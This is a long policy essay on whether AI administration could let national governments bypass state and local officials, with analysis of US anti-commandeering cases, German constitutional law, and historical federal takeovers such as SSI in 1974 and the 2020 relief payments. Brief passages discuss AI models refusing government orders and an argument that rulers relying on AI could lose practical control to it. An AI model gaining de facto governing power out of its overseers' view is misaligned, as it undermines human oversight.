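Software cannot make an arrest or carry a ballot box, so local officials keep whatever leverage they get from doing work in person. Robots might eventually change this. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But ability matters more than price, and according to the same work, robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Until then, AI can mostly help a government make better use of the people it has. Better leads would let each federal officer make more arrests, but a system like the one Rozenshtein imagines would also give officers a far longer list of people to pursue.

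A central system may lack local knowledge. Squitieri, in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, reviews a book by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wants human professionals to keep control of decisions that machines could make. In one example, a teacher postpones a multiplication lesson because the afternoon is unusually warm and the children are restless, conditions that a central algorithm might miss. Pasquale also thinks people can hold a local professional to account more easily than a distant programmer. Squitieri adds that central government has much the same faults as central software, since it makes one decision for everybody, while separate states can try different policies.

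One reply is that local officials write down much of what they know, and AI can read it. That would solve the problem with the apartment complex in Maricopa County once somebody had corrected the map. It would not help with errors that nobody had reported, and a national agency with no local office would probably receive fewer reports.

States also hold many of the records that an AI system would need. Employers report wages every quarter to state unemployment agencies, and the federal government gets the figures from them. If AI makes clerks easier to replace, a state's records could become more useful in bargaining than its staff. Lee wants states to list all their data-sharing agreements and consider not collecting sensitive information. After Washington State passed a law that stopped local police from recording immigration status, its jails could no longer claim the federal payments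 that Alameda County received, and the state set aside money to make up for the loss.

Records are a fragile source of leverage, however, because a state can hand over a database in an afternoon, whereas it has to supply labour every day. The federal copy of wages and addresses will soon be out of date, but federal agencies can also buy data elsewhere. A company owned by airlines sold passenger records to Customs and Border Protection, and immigration agents have used private networks of number-plate cameras. One company's network has more than 83,000 cameras.

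National politicians may prefer to leave the work, the blame and the cost to state and local officials. If a county wrongly stops a family's food aid, the family may blame the county, but if the federal government had replaced county officials with AI, the family could blame only the federal government. *Immigration Enforcement and Constraints on Information Commandeering* (2026), a law review comment, defends states' right to withhold immigration information, partly on the ground that Washington should bear the costs of its own policies. A president who wants to avoid blame and expense will probably not take over an unpopular programme, but could still use monitoring or threats to influence a county's decisions while the county remained publicly responsible for them. Some presidents, however, want credit for a policy, especially one they campaigned on.

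AI companies, or the models themselves, might refuse to take part. Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law and write limits into their contracts with governments, since a government cannot change a contract alone. Its later article doubts that companies can police what governments do, because the contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The Lawfare article reports that the US government has tried to make AI companies remove safeguards. A government could also avoid the companies by running an openly available model itself.

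Even a model that reliably refused illegal orders would protect the states only in some cases, because much of what would weaken them is legal. If Congress told a federal agency to process food aid applications, the model would have no reason to refuse. Training a model to refuse illegal orders might matter more in a dispute over who has the right to decide, but Forethought leaves open what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law.

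*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that rulers who rely on AI can keep their formal authority while the AI becomes what is able to govern in practice. Niu compares this with imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to take all executive power for himself. He and his successors could not deal with all the reports from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could reject a draft, but then he had to work out an answer himself, and in practice the drafts became the decisions. In the same way, a president who replaced county officials with AI could overrule the AI at any time but would know little except what it reported.

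Niu also tests part of the theory on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country's government put more services online, the country became less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. The clearest result depends on only six countries, and Niu concedes that the data cannot show whether digital administrations hide their mistakes or make fewer of them.

The Ming example shows convincingly how a ruler can lose touch with what officials are doing, but it is weaker evidence that rulers would simply exchange one kind of dependence for another. The secretaries were people with their own interests, and a governor has voters to please. Software does not need a larger grant or a looser rule in return for its work, although the company that supplies it might. If one company processed food aid for all fifty states, a president could find that company harder to replace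 than any single state. This is another reason to follow Forethought's advice that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers.

### The case for central automation

Local officials' leverage has often done harm, and central automation could reduce some of that harm. Two families with the same income and rent can get different answers from two county offices. Rozenshtein thinks automated enforcement might fit the constitution's guarantees better than human judgment, because it could treat identical violations identically and might make fewer mistakes. He also expects AI to make public services faster, which would help people waiting for food aid.

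Automation could also stop local officials from obstructing national rights. Under Jim Crow, a national system that registered every eligible voter would have left southern registrars with no applications to refuse. The political scientist William Riker wrote in 1964 that people who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism in the United States. Lee answers that northern states before the Civil War obstructed a federal government that was helping slaveholders. Both examples are sound, and they suggest that the value of local obstruction depends heavily on what the national government is trying to do.

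Some would add that presidential control is more democratic, because the president and vice president are the only officials the whole nation elects. The Supreme Court has used this reasoning to strengthen presidents' control over federal agencies. Taken literally, it would favour an AI system that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions. Rozenshtein considers the argument poor, and suggests that independent and sometimes uncooperative officials may help protect the country from tyranny.

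The system could treat people equally and work quickly without the president controlling it personally. Congress could give it to an agency with published rules, independent appeals and a director whom the president could not easily dismiss, although recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to protect directors from dismissal. Even good safeguards might not survive a change of government. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) argues that reforms which make administration orderly enough for AI can also make that administration easier for a later government to manipulate. For example, a system that one president built to stop county registrars from turning voters away would pass to the next president.

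## What the law lets local officials refuse and national governments do instead

American states have a constitutional right to refuse to help carry out federal law, but the Constitution does not require the federal government to rely on them. The federal government may not order a county clerk to run one of its programmes, but it may hire its own clerk or buy software that does the clerk's job. Germany has almost the opposite arrangement. Its states, the Länder, must carry out most federal laws, and the constitution limits how far the federal government can do the work itself.

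### What American states may refuse

The Supreme Court worked out the anti-commandeering rule mainly in three cases, about radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting.

In the early 1980s only Nevada, South Carolina and Washington had sites that accepted low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated gloves and tools. A 1985 federal law required every state to provide for disposal of its own waste, alone or with other states. A state that missed the last deadline had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm caused by delay. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down this penalty but upheld the law's financial incentives. It held that Congress could not order states either to take the waste or to regulate it, so it could not make them choose between the two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in the Court's opinion that if Congress could give states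 such orders, voters would blame state officials for decisions made in Washington, D.C.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check whether people buying handguns could legally own them. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged the requirement. The Court ruled for them five to four and refused to weigh how small the burden was or how useful the checks were.

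A third federal law, from 1992, barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed some of its own bans so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to keep a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. Congress could still ban sports betting directly, because that ban would bind gamblers and bookmakers rather than states.

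*Printz* left open whether Congress may require states merely to hand over information. Three years later, in *Reno v. Condon*, the Court upheld a federal law that restricts how states disclose drivers' personal details. It reasoned that the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them regulate their citizens. Neither case settles whether a state must share its information about a benefit claimant or a prisoner. The question matters more as AI improves, because a federal agency with good software may need little help from a state's clerks but still need the state's records.

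### Offers of money and threats to withdraw it

Congress can offer states money in return for help that it cannot order them to give. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway grants from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. This put less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget at risk. Congress must make such conditions clear in advance, and they must relate to the purpose of the money.

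In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found a condition on federal funding unconstitutional. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for existing patients. That came to more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The Court allowed the government to withhold only the new money, so states could decline the expansion. Ten states had still not accepted it by the end of 2025, although the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost.

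In the bargaining model, *NFIB* limits how far Congress can raise *g*, the amount a state stands to lose by refusing. The limit is somewhere between 0.5 and 10 percent of the state's budget, but the Court declined to set an exact figure.

Under existing precedent, Congress has to impose or authorize any condition on federal funding, and a president probably cannot add one by decree, as Reason's *Confusion about Commandeering* explains. *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin 2026) reports many rulings against the Trump administration on this ground. The principle also applies outside immigration. Weeks before the 2026 midterms, a federal court ruled that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not tie counterterrorism grants to how localities run elections, according to Law360's *FEMA Can't Tie Grant Funds To Election Process, Court Says*.

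The administration has also put pressure on officials personally. *Agonistic Federalism* describes a turn to criminal law in policy disputes, including the brief arrest of New York City's comptroller as he escorted a man to an immigration hearing. In Minnesota, the Justice Department issued grand jury subpoenas to officials including Governor Tim Walz and the mayor of Minneapolis. A judge threw out the subpoenas in June 2026, ruling that the department was trying to "harass" the state's leaders into enforcing immigration policy (Thompson 2026, *Judge quashes federal subpoenas targeting Walz, Ellison, other MN leaders*).

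### How courts applied the rule in 2026

Most of the year's disputes were about the laws of "sanctuary" states and cities. The federal government sued several of them and mostly lost. In July, Chief Judge Eric Tostrud dismissed its case against Minnesota's laws, as reported in Police1's *Federal judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit targeting Minn. immigration laws* (2026). The government had argued that federal statutes overrode the state's laws. Tostrud answered that if those statutes meant what the government claimed, they would unconstitutionally commandeer the state. Around the start of September, another judge upheld an order by New Jersey's governor that keeps immigration officers out of the non-public parts of state buildings unless, for example, they have a court order.

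In its suit against New York City, the Justice Department said it was not asking the city to help, only to remove obstacles. On October 15 Judge Ramón Reyes called this a false distinction. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin, 2026) quotes his reasoning that, without its laws, the city could not stop its employees from spending time and money detaining people and sharing information for the federal government. Reyes thus treated sharing information as a kind of help, although *Printz* had left that question open. His answer may not carry much weight, because he had already dismissed the case. *Federal judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit challenging NYC sanctuary laws* (Corso, 2026) reported that he did so because the government lacked standing (a sufficient legal stake to sue).

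Earlier in the year, Minnesota had tried to use the rule against federal officers. From the beginning of December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security sent about 3,000 officers to the state, mostly to Minneapolis and St. Paul, in what it called Operation Metro Surge. The state and the two cities sued on January 12, arguing that the operation used up city services and was an unlawful attempt to make local police assist. Federal lawyers replied that the order Minnesota wanted would give its officials "veto power" over immigration enforcement, as quoted in *Biden-Nominated Federal Judge Laughs Minnesota’s Neo-Confederate Lawsuit Out of Court* by the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration.

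On January 31 Judge Katherine Menendez refused to halt the operation. She accepted that the state had presented strong evidence of harm, but thought it was not yet clear which side had the better case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Declines to Pause Minnesota Immigration Agent Surge* (2026). She had no precedent for deciding how many officers would amount to coercion, or how badly they would have to behave.

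*ICE and the Tenth Amendment*, an article in a student law review, defends her decision and adds an argument about motive. The mayor of Minneapolis had said that the president was taking political revenge on the state. If so, the officers would not have left even if the state had agreed to help, so it is hard to call the operation a means of forcing the state to help. This may be good law, but it oddly makes a president with several reasons for punishing a state harder to sue than a president with only one.

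Timing has also hurt the states, which have trouble proving coercion if they sue during a federal operation and trouble proving that they still need protection if they sue afterward. The surge in Minnesota wound down in February, and the Justice Department argued in September that this left the state's case without a basis. The state replied that the operation could resume, quoting the president's "border czar", Tom Homan, who had said "If we need to come back, we'll come back", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison defends Metro Surge lawsuit from DOJ’s motion to dismiss* (2026). Illinois and Chicago brought a similar suit over a 2025 operation. On November 30 a judge dismissed it because many of the agents had left before the suit began, but she gave the state and city until February 1 to file again, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses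 Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

These rulings come from trial judges, and higher courts may reverse some of them, but they are consistent with each other. Under them, a state can refuse to let its own officers help enforce federal law, but it cannot stop federal officers from enforcing that law within the state.

### Replacing local officials is legal

The Court allowed the federal government to take over work that states decline before it had fully worked out the rule against forcing states to do that work. A 1977 law let states regulate strip mining under federal standards and required the Department of the Interior to do it in any state that declined. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) and endorsed it again in *New York*, so the federal government may also lawfully threaten to take over. *Confusion about Commandeering*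 points out that under the Clean Air Act the Environmental Protection Agency applies stricter standards in states that do not cooperate than elsewhere, which gives states a reason to cooperate. Congress had turned to federal officials long before, when it gave federal commissioners the job of returning fugitive slaves after *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) let states stay out of it.

*Printz* shows that the right to refuse a task does little to protect an official's importance. Congress had meant the sheriffs' checks to last only until a national computer system was ready. The FBI opened that system in November 1998, seventeen months after the sheriffs won the right to refuse. A gun dealer now contacts the FBI, or a state agency that has volunteered for the work, and usually gets an answer within minutes. States kept some influence, because the quality of the database depends on the criminal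 and mental health records they send to it.

The same reasoning would apply to AI. In an anti-commandeering case, a court asks whom the federal government is giving orders to. The federal government could use AI to process food aid applications without giving orders to any state officer, no matter how many state officers the system made unnecessary.

### What stands in the way of replacement

Several other laws do restrict replacement. Most are ordinary statutes, which Congress could change.

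| Obstacle | Effect | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes that name a state agency | Give states the decisions on SNAP and Medicaid claims | Congress. The executive can take over only where a statute lets it |
| Merit-staff rules | Reserve SNAP decisions for state civil servants | Congress. The executive can loosen the details |
| Appropriations | Leave a replacement without money unless Congress provides it | Congress, case by case. Ending the requirement would take a constitutional amendment |
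| Privacy law | Slows the matching of records and limits their use | Congress. The executive can do a good deal by itself |
| Elections Clause | Gives the president no power over congressional elections | Congress could replace local officials. Giving the president independent power would take an amendment |
| Limits on federal power | Keep ordinary policing with the states | Constitutional amendment |

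The law that created SNAP makes state agencies responsible for deciding who qualifies. If a state breaks the rules, the Department of Agriculture can withhold administrative money or ask for a court order, but it has no general power to do the state's work. A secretary of agriculture who threatened to start processing a state's applications in January would need a new law to do so. Medicaid similarly requires each state to put a single agency in charge. States that use HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website, may let it make final Medicaid decisions for many applicants, so federal software already does some of this work, but only with the state's consent.

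Congress can also provide by statute for replacing state administrators. A 1980 law requires the federal government to take over the medical decisions on Social Security disability claims from any state that fails badly or gives up the job. The government must wait at least 180 days before taking over and give the state's displaced staff a preference in federal hiring. Under this law, a president could replace such a state's administrators without going back to Congress, but could not take the work from a state that was doing it properly.

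The merit-staff rule for SNAP requires the state employees who certify applicants to work under a merit system, in which the state hires for competence and not political loyalty. The Department of Agriculture has read this to mean that these employees must conduct the interviews and make the decisions, though private call centres may answer general questions and software may do the arithmetic. The rule's drafters did not have AI agents in mind. A department that favoured automation might argue that a caseworker who approved two hundred AI decisions an hour had still certified each one, and a court would have to decide whether the statute allowed that. The rule restricts the states more than Washington because it applies to state agencies' personnel, and it would no longer apply if Congress moved the whole programme to a federal agency.

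The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved, and federal law requires agencies to spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, so an agency cannot use money for reimbursing states to pay for a federal system that replaces them. This has been a strong practical barrier, since hiring tens of thousands of caseworkers would require a large, conspicuous budget item. AI could weaken this barrier, because an agency might pay for a pilot system out of its existing technology budget, describe it as a tool for checking the states' work, and ask Congress for authority only once the system was running.

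Privacy law is the obstacle the executive can most easily get around by itself. Under the Privacy Act, as amended in 1988, a federal agency that matches computer records to check benefit claims normally needs a written agreement and the approval of an internal board. It must also verify the result and notify the claimant before it cuts off a payment. But the board consists of the agency's own officials, and the agency can announce a new "routine use" for its records if that use is compatible with the reason it collected them. Tax records have stronger protection, because the tax code lists who may see them and for what purposes. States can also resist in court. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded detailed records on SNAP recipients from every state, and a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the department from cutting off money to states that had sued.

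The Constitution's Elections Clause requires each state's legislature to set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, but lets Congress change almost all of those rules. The clause gives the president no role. Congress could create a federal agency to register voters and count votes in these elections. It could also give orders to local officials, because federal appeals courts held in the 1990s that the clause lets Congress make states carry out the national voter registration law at their own expense. County clerks therefore have less protection from Congress than sheriffs do.

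Congress has less explicit power over presidential elections. The constitution lets it choose the date and leaves the method of appointing electors to state legislatures. States also decide who may vote, within limits set by constitutional amendments, and run elections for their own offices. A federal takeover could leave a county holding one election for governor while a federal agency held another for Congress on the same day. A president cannot order a takeover alone, but might be able to control the agency if Congress created it.

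The federal government also has no general power to police. It can hire as many officers as Congress will pay for to enforce federal law, but an ordinary burglary in Ohio is a state matter. A federal AI system could not lawfully take over all of a city police force's work, though it could take over the tasks that the force's officers now do for the federal government.

### Germany protects the work itself

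Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Länder (states) carry out federal laws in their own right unless the constitution provides otherwise. Article 84 limits federal supervision of this work to whether the Länder act lawfully. On some subjects the Länder act on federal commission, and Article 85 requires them to follow federal ministers' instructions. Articles 86 and 87 govern the federation's own administration, which includes the foreign service, border police and large social insurance bodies. Article 108 gives the Länder a large share of tax collection.

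A German Land has no equivalent of the right that Sheriff Printz won. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court held that North Rhine-Westphalia had to follow a federal minister's instructions about licensing a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, even if the Land thought them wrong. But a Land does have a claim to do the administrative work itself. The court enforced this principle in 2007 when it struck down the joint offices that the Federal Employment Agency and local authorities ran to provide benefits for the long-term unemployed. Parliament had to amend the constitution in 2010 to keep the offices.

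Amending the German constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, where the governments of the Länder (states) sit. The Länder can therefore demand something in return for their agreement. In 2017 they agreed to let a federal company manage the motorways, as part of a package that also promised them nearly €10 billion more a year. American state governments have no comparable vote in Washington.

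The protection has gaps that AI could widen. Article 108 allows a federal law to move taxes to federal offices if this would make collection considerably better or easier. Good software might meet that test, though the Bundesrat would still have to consent. Article 87 has a larger gap, because it lets the federation create a new central agency by ordinary law for any subject on which it can legislate, whereas new regional and local branches require an urgent need and the Bundesrat's consent. The Constitutional Court has limited these central agencies to tasks that one office can perform for the whole country without branches or help from the Länder. This limit excluded most mass administration when every file needed a clerk nearby. If AI let a single office in Berlin decide millions of housing benefit claims, the same test might permit far more than it did in 1962, when the court devised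 it.

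## Past cases in which national governments replaced local administrators

The US federal government could legally take over many of the states' tasks long before computers existed, and it has sometimes done so. Its attempts show what a national government needs besides legal permission. Two are especially well documented. In 1974 a federal agency took over cash aid for poor people who were old, blind or disabled from state and local welfare offices. In 2020 a single law sent some pandemic relief through the federal tax agency and some through the states, so the two routes can be compared under the same conditions.

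### Aid to the old, blind and disabled, 1974

For almost forty years the states ran this aid with the help of federal money. They did the work, but they paid very different amounts. In July 1972 an old person with no other income could get anything from $75 to $250 a month, depending on the state, according to the Senate Finance Committee staff report *The Supplemental Security Income Program* (1977). That October Congress replaced the state programmes with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which guaranteed $130 a month nationwide. It gave the job to the Social Security Administration, which already paid federal pensions from offices across the country and had a reputation for accuracy. The agency had 14 months from the law's passage to get ready. It had been planning for the change since early 1971, and its officials expressed no doubt that they could manage it.

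The agency first had to find out who the recipients were, and only the states and counties knew. *Administering Social Security* (2010), a history that the agency published, describes how staff at 1,350 state and local welfare offices copied details from their files onto computer forms. The agency had 2.8 million records by June 1973 and received another million by the end of the year. Many were wrong because some states had only paper files, a lot of the information was out of date, and the copying introduced new mistakes. In 745,000 cases the agency could not verify the person's Social Security number. It wrote to all of these people and resolved 501,000 cases, but thousands of people still entered the new programme under temporary numbers that the agency had made up.

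For most of 1973 the takeover made the federal government more dependent on the states. About half of them had been paying some recipients more than SSI would, so in July Congress threatened to withhold Medicaid money from any that did not make up the difference. A state could pay this supplement itself or have the Social Security Administration add it to the federal cheque. The agency wanted states to choose the second option, and to choose quickly, because its programmers could not finish the software without knowing each state's rules. Several states realized this and held out for better terms. The agency had wanted simple rules but accepted up to three payment zones within a state and five types of living arrangement. The last state decided on December 18, two weeks before the programme began.

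In terms of the bargaining model, the agency had given up the old arrangement before its replacement worked, so its option of acting alone was at its worst when it had to negotiate. This benefited the states. The threat to Medicaid weakened their position by raising what a state stood to lose.

Accounts of the first weeks differ. The Social Security Administration's history says that on January 2, 1974, the agency paid 95 percent of recipients correctly and on time. It counted 3.2 million recipients at the start, all but about 150,000 from the state rolls, so even on this account some 160,000 people got the wrong amount or nothing. The Senate staff wrote that a substantial proportion of those who received cheques got the wrong amount, and called the early months a "near total administrative breakdown". Neither source is neutral, since the agency was writing about itself and the staff worked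 for a committee that had helped write the law and might have preferred to blame the people who carried it out.

The accounts agree on what happened in the offices. Thousands of people came in at once to ask about missing or incorrect payments, and some offices reached capacity within 15 minutes of opening. In New York City, the queues extended outside in freezing weather, and the agency hired 22 heated buses for people to wait in. Staff often could not look up cases because the new database was designed for 20,000 transactions a day and received more than 60,000 in the first week. By May, over 600,000 new claims were still unresolved.

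The agency was also short of staff. It had first estimated that SSI would need 18,000 additional employees. The Nixon administration reduced this to 15,000, but in 1973 the agency got permission to hire only 9,000 for SSI, plus 3,000 for its other programmes. In 1974 it budgeted for about 233,000 hours of overtime a week, equivalent to some 5,800 full-time employees. That is close to the shortfall of 6,000 between the 15,000 employees the Nixon administration thought SSI needed and the 9,000 it got, although some of the overtime probably went to other programmes.

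Mistakes continued after the queues had gone. In 1977 the Senate staff reported that the agency had found errors in almost one case in four in its own checks, and that the agency was overpaying recipients by more than $500 million a year. GAO's *Supplemental Security Income Quality Assurance System* (1978) put total overpayments at over $1.4 billion by the end of 1976. The states may not have done much better, since all of their records had flaws of some kind, and an office that works from outdated files cannot pay everybody correctly.

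In *Agency under Stress* (1990), the political scientist Martha Derthick puts much of the blame on how American presidents and legislatures make policy, since they gave the agency a complicated job and paid little attention to whether it could do it. Congress changed the law four times in 1973 alone, so programmers were still writing code in the last days of December and had no time to test it properly. The Senate staff put more weight on the overconfidence of the agency, which had decided to build a new, highly automated computer system when it might have adapted the one it used for pensions.

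Nevertheless, the takeover lasted. Most of the missing software was in place by 1976, and the agency still runs SSI today, for more than seven million people. The states kept one important part of the work, deciding whether applicants were disabled. The number of disability claims they handled nearly doubled between 1973 and 1975, partly because of SSI. A decade later, state agencies were able to refuse to go on reviewing disability cases because the 1974 takeover had left that work with them.

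### Relief payments and unemployment benefits, 2020

Congress passed the CARES Act on March 27, 2020, as the pandemic was closing businesses. The law gave most adults $1,200, plus $500 for each young child, and required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to send the money. It also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them by 13 weeks and opened them to self-employed people. The states, which run unemployment insurance, administered these three measures.

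The IRS began sending payments 15 days after the law passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020). It had taken about ten weeks to start a similar programme in 2008, and by 2020 it had a fifth fewer staff than in 2008. By the end of May it had issued 160.4 million payments worth $269 billion. Congress gave it $500.7 million to run the scheme, about $3 for each of those payments.

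The IRS could work this fast because it already had almost everything it needed, and most people did not have to apply. Its records included the income, and usually the address, of anyone who had recently filed a tax return. Many filers had also given a bank account for their refund, and three quarters of the payments went by direct deposit. The IRS used other federal agencies' records for pensioners and SSI recipients who filed no return.

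People outside these records were much harder to reach. An estimated 12 million had incomes too low to require a tax return and received none of the federal benefits whose records the IRS was using. The IRS asked them to register online, when public libraries were closed and almost half of adults with household incomes below $30,000 had no computer. In *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, Holtzblatt calls the IRS's work impressive overall but asks why some of the neediest families were still waiting. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *New Treasury Department, IRS, and Census Study Finds Economic Impact Payments Quickly* (2023) announced a study by federal researchers, which found that most eligible people got the first payment and that differences between racial groups were limited. The Treasury was assessing its own programme, but Congress's auditors also found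 that the payments went mostly to the right people. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022) gives an error rate of about 2 percent.

The states had a harder time. They needed an average of 25 days to make the first $600 payment, 38 days to pay the first self-employed claimant and 50 days to begin the extra weeks of benefits, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021). The slowest took 111 days to start one of the programmes. New claims had risen to ten times their usual level within three weeks, and states had too few staff, unclear federal guidance and old computer systems, some dating from the 1970s, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). The share of people claiming ordinary unemployment benefits who received their first payment within 21 days fell from about 97 percent in March 2020 to 52 percent in June.

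Old computers also affected what Congress put in the law. Senators had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but they settled on $600 for everyone because state mainframes could not calculate individual amounts, according to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020). RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) judges that individual top-ups were possible but impractical, noting that states already work out each claimant's average weekly wage. States estimated that they would need six to eight months to set up a cap at previous earnings, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020), whose party had voted for one.

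Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, calculated that with the flat amount, 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned, and the median worker could receive 145 percent of lost wages. Congress had chosen $600 to match the average wage, but most workers earn less than the average, and the pandemic hit low-paid workers hardest. Early research found no sign that the payments were reducing employment overall. Still, Congress had passed a cruder policy than many of its members wanted because of the limits of equipment that belonged to the states. The states had not sought this and gained nothing from it, so dependence on local administrators can constrain a national government even when those administrators have no wish to resist.

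Fraud was also far worse in the unemployment programmes. In a later report, again called *Unemployment Insurance*, GAO estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Twenty of the 50 states and territories that answered the inspector general had skipped some federally required checks.

This comparison shows more about the records each program needed than about whether the federal government was better than the states at paying people. The IRS had the easier job because it needed last year's income and a bank account. A state had to find out whether someone had lost a job, why, and whether they were still out of work the following week, and it often had no wage records for self-employed people. If Congress had told the IRS to pay unemployment benefits in April 2020, the IRS would have had to ask the states for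 most of this information.

The federal government continued to depend on the states to pay unemployment benefits. The $600 payments ended in July, and in August President Trump used disaster relief funds to provide a smaller supplement without waiting for Congress. This money went as grants to the states that agreed to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). South Dakota declined. In the summer of 2021, about half the states withdrew from some or all of the federal unemployment programmes before they were due to expire in September. Their governors argued that the benefits were discouraging people from working. The programmes rested on agreements that a state could end with 30 days' notice, so the Biden administration had no clear legal authority to keep paying people in the states that withdrew. It also had no system of its own for paying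 them.

### Five cases of refusal or rivalry

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation*, a textbook chapter, describes how each state legislature was supposed to raise its share through its own taxes. The states paid only about half of what Congress asked for in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2017). The Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015) describes Congress as having to choose between forcing the states to pay and going around them with its own taxes. In February 1781, Congress asked for the power to collect import duties, but every state had to agree, and first Rhode Island and then New York blocked it. The new constitution gave Congress the power to tax, and in the summer of 1789 it passed a tariff and set up federal customs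 houses within weeks of each other. A few hundred officers were enough because most imports came through a few ports, and the duties supplied most federal revenue for decades. A tax on whiskey was much harder to collect because inspectors had to visit distillers in the countryside. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against it in 1794, President Washington had to call on the states for about 13,000 militiamen.

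A 1793 law let slaveholders bring a person they had captured as an escaped slave before a federal judge or a local magistrate. Because there were few federal judges, slaveholders relied heavily on the magistrates. After *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), Massachusetts and several other northern states barred their officials from taking part and closed their jails to slaveholders. Congress responded in 1850 with federal commissioners, who earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for setting them free. The accused could not testify, and federal marshals could order bystanders to help with a capture. The historian Stanley Campbell found in *The Slave Catchers* (1970) that federal tribunals sent back about four out of five of the people brought before them. But the tribunals dealt with only a couple of hundred people in ten years, while slaveholders reported 1,011 escapes to the census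 for a single year. Commissioners could decide a case in minutes, but marshals still had to find and hold the person, often in a hostile city. In 1854, the government needed soldiers along the streets of Boston to remove one man, Anthony Burns, at a cost that historians often put at $40,000.

In the 1960s local registrars in the Deep South kept Black citizens off the electoral rolls with literacy tests, short opening hours and long delays. The Justice Department sued one county at a time. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age. The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended the tests and let the attorney general send federal examiners to register voters in the worst counties. Examiners started work within days, and by the end of the year about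 250,000 Black citizens had newly registered, roughly a third of them with examiners. Most of the others registered with local officials, many of whom probably preferred this to having an examiner arrive. In the law's first years, examiners went to only about 60 of the more than 500 counties it covered, so the threat of sending examiners seems to have achieved more than the examiners did. Local officials still ran the polling places, and the Justice Department had to send observers to watch them.

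In 1850, Congress helped slaveholders by giving federal officers the power to decide individual cases that local officials had refused to decide as Congress wished. It used much the same method in 1965 to help the descendants of enslaved people.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 asked each state to set up an exchange, a website where people could compare health insurance plans and get subsidies, and required the federal government to run one for any state that did not. Its drafters expected most states to accept, but 36 were relying on the federal site, HealthCare.gov, when it opened in October 2013, many of them because their leaders opposed the law. The site crashed, and only six people enrolled on the first day. After an emergency repair it worked for most users by December, and more than five million people had chosen a plan through it by the following spring. By March 2014 the government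 had committed about $840 million to the site and the systems behind it. State exchanges did not always do better, and Oregon abandoned its own for the federal one after failing to enrol anybody fully online. Opponents of the law then argued in court that it allowed subsidies only on exchanges "established by the State". If the Supreme Court had agreed, millions of people would have lost their subsidies and the federal site would have been of little use to them, but the court ruled for the government in 2015.

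Brazil's Bolsa Família bypassed state governors by relying on municipalities. President Lula created the programme in 2003 to make monthly payments to poor families. Governors had often used federal social spending to win support, and in *Avoiding Governors* (2016) the political scientist Tracy Fenwick argues that the programme succeeded partly because it gave them no role. Municipal staff interview families and enter their details in a national register. A ministry in Brasília selects the recipients, and a federal bank pays them through a card, so no governor or mayor handles the money. The programme reached about 11 million families within three years, at a cost of around half a percent of national income. But the ministry needed more than 5,500 municipalities to find and interview those families, and it soon began paying municipalities according to how well they kept their records. Brazil's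 constitution makes municipalities members of the federation in their own right, so the president could deal with them directly. Fenwick finds that presidents had more trouble bypassing provincial governors in Argentina, where governors have more control over local governments.

### What replacement required

In each of these cases, the national government needed legal authority, data on individuals, staff, and a way to deliver the result. It delivered benefits through a payment channel, returned fugitives under armed escort, and registered voters through a list that the local registrar had to accept.

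| Case | Legal authority | Data on individuals | Staff | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import duties, 1789 | New constitution | Hardly any: officers inspected cargoes | A few hundred port officers | Payment at the port |
| Fugitive slaves, 1850 | Act of Congress | From slaveholders | Commissioners, marshals, soldiers | Armed escort |
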